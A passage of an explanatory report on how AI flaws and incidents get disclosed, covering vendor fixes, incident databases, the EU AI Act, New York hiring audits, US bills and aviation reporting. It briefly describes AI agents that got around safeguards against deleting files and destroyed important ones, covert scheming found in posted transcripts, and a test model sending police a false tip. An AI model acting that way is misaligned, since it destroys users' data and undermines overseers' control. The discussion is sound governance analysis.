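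The act covers threats to computer systems and defences against them, so it probably wouldn't protect a retailer that told its competitors how often its chatbot misstates refund rules.

### When the flaw is a wrong answer

A company that reports an attack can present itself as the victim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that security reporting assumes an attacker and a harmed operator, while safety reporting concerns harm that the AI does to other people. A bank may therefore share news of a hack freely but keep quiet about a biased credit model because it fears lawsuits.

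Testers also have a harder time confirming that a vendor has fixed a wrong answer. A conventional flaw usually reappears whenever someone repeats the same steps, so a tester can quickly see whether a patch works. If a chatbot gets a refund question wrong 3% of the time, a single test after an update has a 97% chance of producing a correct answer even if nothing has changed. The tester would need 99 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen below 3%. An update may also fix this answer and make others worse, so "fixed" has to mean an agreed error rate on an agreed set of questions.

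A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the wrong company if the deployer can't repair the model. A retailer whose chatbot gets refunds wrong, for example, can only block refund questions, send them to a person or switch the chatbot off. Its vendor may in turn depend on a frontier lab. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

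The largest obstacle for outside researchers is lack of access. They can't run a hospital's sepsis model on its patients or see whom a lender rejected. Coordinated disclosure therefore puts the least pressure on companies that deploy predictive systems whose errors are hardest for the people affected to notice.

Most wrong answers are of no use to attackers, so researchers can disclose them sooner. A researcher should give the company time to check the finding, but has little reason to wait for a complete repair.

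CVE numbers already cover some AI products, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot, but only for security flaws. If a sepsis model missed more cases after an update, a similar public number for that failure would let hospitals check whether they had the affected version.

### Microsoft's quiet fix

Even a security flaw in an AI product can stay off the list. Microsoft sells an assistant called Microsoft 365 Copilot that can read and summarise a company's files. Copilot is supposed to record every file it opens, and customers use this audit log to investigate leaks and comply with privacy law. On 4 July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes left no record, and he reported this to Microsoft the same day.

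Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives his account of the next six weeks. By 10 July the product was behaving differently, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish the day after. It would not assign a CVE number, because customers would get the fix without having to do anything. It later added that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

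He published the flaw himself and also learned that another security company's technology chief had reported it about a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had known about it for months without telling its customers or the public.

Microsoft's reason makes sense if a CVE only tells customers to install a patch. But the fix couldn't restore missing records, so a hospital that had relied on the log to show who opened patients' files needed to know that the log might be incomplete, even if it had nothing to install. The researcher found the flaw by accident, so he thinks the gaps were common, though only Microsoft could count them. His company gained from the publicity because it sells software that monitors suspicious behaviour, but he didn't need to exaggerate the main fact, that customers hadn't been told.

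Both kinds of pressure affected this case. The flaw became public because the researcher was free to publish it, and Microsoft repaired it before the agreed date. But there was no official notice, which would have reached customers who don't read security blogs. Most AI services run on the provider's computers, so their flaws could often go without an official notice too.

Some makers of free software also skip the notice. In May 2026 Anthropic knew of 97 patches for flaws it had reported, and nine of those flaws had no public identifier, according to figures quoted on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list.

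### Reporting systems for AI flaws

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting AI flaws with a much broader scope than CVE. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that could violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that misstates refund rules would qualify, even if nobody intended or suffered harm.

In their 2026 paper, Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" its software equivalent. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The researchers found little sign that developers published the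 reports they received or shared them with competitors, even when a rival's model probably had the same flaw.

FLARE-AI, the tool they built in response, opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool directs to specialist authorities. The answers determine the later questions. Users must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to several developers and databases at once.

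The tool could save researchers much repeated work, but nobody has yet measured whether it increases reports or speeds up repairs. It also doesn't require developers to act. It is better suited to flaws in widely used general-purpose models than to a fault that only one hospital can see.

MITRE offers companies a confidential alternative. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that in April 2025 it launched a site where they can report attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, feeding it malicious data or cloning a voice. Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE shares reports with other organisations but has no route to public disclosure. Its form had 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Confidentiality may persuade a bank to describe an attack it would otherwise hide. A bank whose model makes bad predictions has less reason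 to use the site, and its customers would not see the report.

### More reports than people can check

The security system that AI reporting might copy is struggling to handle the number of flaws being reported. VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the US government's vulnerability database now adds detailed information only to the highest-risk entries.

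Finding a possible flaw now takes much less work than checking or repairing one. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidates in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000. By November, Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 candidates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers. The team behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because it didn't consider them vulnerabilities.

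Anthropic's own summary lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, compared with about 4% on VulnCheck's count. The gap may exist partly because Anthropic waits for a period after a flaw is patched before releasing the details. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares the two sets of figures and concludes that only some of VulnCheck's criticism holds up. He also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. On either count, maintainers have yet to fix most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them.

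A deadline can make a reluctant vendor act, but it doesn't help when a few volunteers have hundreds of reports to check. Publishing on schedule anyway exposes users to known flaws that have no fix, while repeated extensions make the deadline ineffective.

Reports of wrong answers could multiply even faster, because a popular chatbot may produce thousands a day and anyone can recognise some of them. A tool that sends one report to a dozen recipients also creates a dozen reports to check. A retailer would learn more from one report showing that 30 of 1,000 sampled refund answers were wrong, with the questions and the model's version included, than from 30 separate complaints.

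## What reaches the public record, and rules meant to widen it

No government keeps a public list of AI failures across all industries. US regulators publish reports on medical devices and car crashes, but these reports don't cover a retailer's chatbot or a lender's credit model. People who want to know how often such systems fail mostly rely on databases built from news stories.

### Databases built on the news

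Members of the public submit links, usually to news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor launched in 2020. An editor decides whether each link describes a new incident or adds to one already listed. AIAAIC, which the communications consultant Charlie Pownall started in 2019, also lists controversies, such as a disputed use of facial recognition that nobody has shown to be harmful. The OECD's monitor automatically scans news from around the world, picks out articles about AI and harm, and groups those about the same event. It also counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

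All three therefore lean toward the kinds of failure that journalists choose to cover. In January 2024 a chatbot used by the parcel company DPD swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad the company was. The customer posted screenshots, and news outlets in several countries picked up the story, although the harm was trivial. If a credit model turned away 1,000 reliable borrowers a year, reporters would have no comparable incident to describe.

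Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026) conclude that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that is chronic or spread thinly over many people. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026) add that technical failures in which nobody dies are especially likely to be missing, and that a report can take months to enter a database.

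The totals are also hard to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), incidents in the OECD's database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how likely each use is to cause harm. If AI use grew by 25% and journalists became 20% more likely to cover each failure, the count would rise by 50% (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5) even if each use were no more likely to cause harm.

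### Six places where a failure can drop out

A failure has to pass six stages to become an entry in a database:

- **Detection:** somebody notices that the output was wrong.
- **Attribution:** somebody works out that the AI system was responsible, and not, say, a clerk.
- **Recording:** somebody writes it down in a form that others can find.
- **Disclosure:** the account gets outside the company, with or without its consent.
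- **Capture:** a journalist or an editor picks it up and the database adds it.
- **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition. A near miss fails here if the database accepts only actual harm.

Even a company with unusual resources can be slow to detect a failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that the frontier lab Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

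Differences between companies at each stage multiply. Suppose two retailers' chatbots each fail 1,000 times in a year, and every failure is within the database's scope. The secretive retailer detects 50% of its failures, and 5% of those it records become public. The open retailer detects 90%, and 50% of those it records become public. If the other stages are the same for both, the database will contain 18 times as many failures from the open retailer.

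| Stage | Share that passes (secretive) | Failures left | Share that passes (open) | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 | 90% | 900 |
| Attribution | 60% | 300 | 60% | 540 |
| Recording | 70% | 210 | 70% | 378 |
| Disclosure | 5% | 10.5 | 50% | 189 |
| Capture | 80% | 8.4 | 80% | 151.2 |
| Scope | 100% | 8.4 | 100% | 151.2 |

The open retailer has about 151 entries and the secretive one about 8, so the open one looks 18 times worse even though their chatbots are equally bad. Disclosure accounts for a factor of 10 and detection for a factor of 1.8. Even if the secretive retailer's chatbot failed 10,000 times, the retailer would have only 84 entries and would still look safer. Real disclosure rates are unknown, but they may well be low, given that companies themselves reported only 1.7% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample to investors.

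A buyer who ranks vendors by their number of entries would therefore often reward secrecy. Comparing one company with itself over time is safer. If the same share of the secretive retailer's failures always drops out at each stage, a rise from 8 entries to 16 means that its failures have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues recommend trends for this reason. They start with a precise question, such as how many customers who ask a chatbot about refunds get a wrong answer each month. They then estimate the changes in harm and use separately. If harm grows faster than use, each use has become more dangerous. They give no answer if the top of the plausible range for either number is more than 100 times the bottom.

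A single company's decision to publish data can change the yearly count of AI harms far more than a change in how its product behaves. One test case looked at chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, so most of the increase in cases must have come from the other six. Those included three broad accounts, one of them based on figures that OpenAI had released about its own users.

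### How failures come out without the company's consent

Courts publish some failures that companies would have kept quiet. The wrong answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt, is well known because he refused to drop a claim for a few hundred dollars and the tribunal posted its reasons online. If the airline had refunded him at the start, probably nobody else would have heard of it. Court records are a poor sample of AI failures because companies can settle the cases they expect to lose, and few customers will spend months on a small claim.

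Leaks show what companies write down when they don't expect outsiders to read it. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM slides reporting that its Watson cancer software had given "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice. In 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt received about 100 gigabytes of Tesla files from a former employee. They included more than 2,400 complaints about unintended acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking. They also included instructions to give customers the results of technical reviews only by word of mouth, not by email or voicemail. A complaint doesn't prove a fault in the software, since drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal. But the files showed that Tesla had collected the complaints systematically, which outsiders could not have learned from individual drivers.

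Journalists and researchers can also test a system themselves if it is open to the public. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had launched to advise businesses. The chatbot wrongly said that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of workers' tips. Such tests require no leak or lawsuit, and anyone can repeat them, but they aren't possible for a model that only a company's staff can run.

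A regulator with legal powers can expose failures that a company hasn't disclosed. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to check its accuracy. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed or searched innocent customers. In one five-day period it raised more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores for a single image of one person. Rite Aid hadn't told customers about the system and had discouraged employees from mentioning it. The company disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. Shoppers stopped by a guard could not have known that software had picked them out, so few of these errors could have reached the public record through customer complaints.

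Different failures reach the public record by different routes. Outside tests find errors in public chatbots, lawsuits reveal harm to people who know they were harmed, and leaks depend on a disgruntled or conscientious employee. A biased model at a mid-sized insurer with loyal staff could stay out of the public record for years.

### Failures that users post themselves

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched social media, rather than the news, for cases of **scheming**, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or makers don't share. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. After filtering, scoring and merging duplicates, they found 698 incidents with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. For example, some AI agents got around safeguards against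 deleting files and destroyed important ones.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Growing use might, because many more people may have been running AI agents by March. The 698 incidents also include behaviour that was disobedient but not secret. Screenshots are also easy to fake, unlike links to conversations on the provider's own website.

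The study shows that public posts hold many failures that news-based databases miss. It reveals little about companies that deploy AI because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge, confidentiality keeps professional users from sharing their transcripts. The method therefore misses more when the work is more sensitive. For example, a bank employee whose agent deletes a client's files would probably lose her job for posting the conversation.

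### What Europe's reporting duty will and won't make public

The EU's AI Act takes a more direct approach by requiring reports. The main duty, set out in *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), falls on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to score borrowers or sort job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices such products) in the country where it happened, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer takes on this duty if it can't reach the provider.

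The European Commission's draft guidance interprets the duty to report serious incidents broadly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that an indirect link to the harm is enough, as when a doctor relies on a system's wrong analysis of a medical image, or a bank denies a loan because of a faulty assessment. DLA Piper (2025) reports widespread complaints from industry that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and a company unsure whether a harm is "serious" has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't.

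Providers of medical devices that use AI have a much narrower reporting duty under the AI Act. According to the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already covers injuries. Bias in a diagnostic model could therefore be reported under the AI Act, and a tumour missed by the same model under device law.

The public may see little of what is reported. National authorities must pass every report to the Commission, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement that anyone combine the reports or publish them. This seems inconsistent with the Commission's stated aims, which include building public trust (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). An authority could still publish anonymized summaries, and a good yearly summary might be more useful to other deployers than hundreds of raw reports.

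The law amending the EU AI Act, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires the Commission's AI Office to publish its enforcement decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now has sole charge of systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It will receive the serious-incident reports for the providers it supervises. A failure that leads to a fine will therefore become public, but one that the company reports and promptly repairs may not.

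Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but providers probably have nothing that they must report under it until the rules that define which systems are high-risk take effect. The 2026 amendment postponed those rules until December 2027 or August 2028, the same dates as for deployers' duties under Article 26.

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. According to the amendment's recitals, a provider may also keep selling copies of an unchanged model under the same exemption. A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never face a reporting duty for it.

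Few other laws cover ordinary deployers. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since adopted one, and New York State's takes effect in 2027, but Mengesha and colleagues note that both apply to a handful of frontier developers and don't require public disclosure.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried compulsory publication on a small scale. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify applicants. The summary shows how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or gives them high scores, and compares each group's rate with the highest rate.

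For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audits, posted by fewer than one in 20 of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiters can overrule the software's score may conclude that it is exempt, and some of the 391 may have used no such tool. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Buyers face the same difficulty with a silent firm, which may or may not have tested its product.

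The city could have asked employers which tools they used, but it did little checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, as might be expected when applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

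The penalties also give employers little reason to publish. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation. If an audit shows that a tool selects Black applicants at 60% of the rate for white applicants, publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination. The law doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool, so the employer might reasonably withhold the audit and risk a fine. The audits that do appear probably make hiring software as a whole look fairer than it is, since employers with good results have the least to lose by posting them.

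### Voluntary reporting in Congress

The main US proposal to cover flaws in all kinds of AI would not require anyone to report them. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026, H.R. 9333) on 18 June. Ross's office compares it to the national database of software vulnerabilities run by NIST, the US standards agency.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a revised text that Ross offered two days later, would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. The amendment's definition of a flaw closely follows the broad one that Longpre and colleagues proposed. NIST would also convene companies and researchers to agree on terms, ways to rank flaws by severity, and norms for when to publish.

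The revised text treats incidents more cautiously than flaws. NIST would only consider a voluntary process for tracking them, assess whether it would be worth the cost, and report to Congress within three years. The bill contains no penalty for withholding an incident and no protection from lawsuits for reporting one, so a hospital's lawyers would have much the same objections as they do now. The bill would mostly help people who already want to report something but don't know where, which is a bigger problem for outside researchers than for deployers.

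A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would require "developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence models", but not ordinary deployers, to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. According to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, the reports would stay confidential, and material created only to prepare a report could not be used in court against the developer that filed it. Fines could reach $2 million per violation per day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

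Federal agencies have moved faster on frontier labs. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its operator's controls during training or testing. Hoefer notes that the practices also cover near misses and include steps for developers to preserve evidence and analyse the cause. A retailer could use the same method, but the guidance isn't written for retailers.

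### How aviation protects people who report

Advocates of AI incident reporting often cite aviation, where a failure to share a report of a near miss once had fatal results. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

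The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over handling the reports as a neutral party. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Someone who makes a mistake sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts may call to clarify details, then return the strip as proof that the person reported. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and add many of the reports to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or the manufacturer.

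The protection has two parts. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report as evidence in enforcement. And if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record a finding against the pilot but won't impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unfit to hold the licence;
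- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use the underlying facts. Aviation therefore combines mandatory, public reporting of accidents with voluntary, anonymous reporting of near misses.

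The bargain NASA's scheme offers pilots would only partly work for AI. It protects them from the regulator, which they fear most, and they also have an unusual personal interest in safety because they are on the plane. A data analyst at a retailer has no licence to lose, and her employer is more afraid of lawsuits from customers, against which NASA's scheme gives no formal immunity. The federal law that shields hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations is a closer model for that problem.

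Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI incident reports than in aviation ones. Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, but only one airline may use a particular chatbot, so a report about it could identify the airline. NASA warns that the aviation reports it collects can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Aviation accident rates can be calculated because accidents are hard to hide and the number of flights is known, but few deployers publish how many decisions their AI systems make.

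The schemes differ most in what they compel and what they publish:

| Scheme | Who reports | Compulsory | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Yes, in practice from December 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
| New York City's law | Employers using covered hiring tools | Yes | Summary of a yearly bias audit |
| H.R. 9333 (proposed) | Anyone willing | No | A flaw database, with publication rules undecided |
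| NASA's system | Individual aviation workers | No | Anonymous accounts |

### Compulsory, voluntary or both

A voluntary reporting scheme tends to attract careful companies and minor failures, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to stay away. A compulsory scheme also stops a company from gaining an advantage by hiding its failures. Bloomberg Government quotes the head of a deepfake-detection company as arguing that suppliers would fix more problems before a sale if they knew their customers had to disclose them. McGregor told the same outlet that without official safety statistics, people blame even the most responsible company in an industry for harm done by the least responsible.

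Voluntary schemes have the advantage when the reporter knows something an inspector could not find. A regulator can check whether a hospital reported a death, but can hardly check whether it reported that a nurse caught a wrong dose in time. This is the main reason to combine voluntary and compulsory reporting. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wants reporting to be compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a US reporting hub that would accept reports of both harms and hazards, using the OECD's definitions.

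Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a sweeping mandate would burden developers and deployers and produce little useful information. The objection is strong if each failure needs its own report. If a retailer's chatbot misleads 600 customers a month and each loses $30, customers lose $216,000 a year. If each report took $50 of staff time, reporting every case would cost the retailer $360,000 a year, more than the customers lost. But checking 1,000 conversations each quarter, at $2 each, and reporting the error rate would cost $8,000 a year and give the regulator more information. Even this would be harder for a small hospital to afford than for a large chain, so a mandate might need to require vendors to test the models they sell.

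Thierer also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make a mandate hard to pass. The Future Society's director of US AI governance replies that taking part reduces the risk, because a company that learned from other companies' incidents and improved its system has evidence that it acted reasonably. Both can be right, because a report is evidence of care if the company promptly fixes the problem, but otherwise it mainly helps a plaintiff show what the company knew and when, as Hoefer warns.

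Lawmakers could protect the report but not the facts behind it, as the law on hospitals' safety reports does. An injured patient could still obtain the model's logs and her own medical record, but not the hospital's analysis of what went wrong, which may be the hardest part for her to reconstruct. That loss is easier to justify if other hospitals can read the analysis than if it stays in a regulator's files.

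A disclosure mandate also does nothing about failures that are lost before a company could disclose them. If a law raised the secretive retailer's disclosure rate from 5% to 90%, its entries would rise from 8 to 151. But 790 of its 1,000 failures would still be missing because the retailer never detected them, never traced them to the chatbot or never wrote them down. The retailer might also respond by looking less hard. If it cut its detection rate from 50% to 10%, the public would see about 30 entries, still more than before the law, but the retailer would notice only 100 failures instead of 500 and could fix far fewer. A law that also required regular testing would prevent this, but complying would cost every covered company more.
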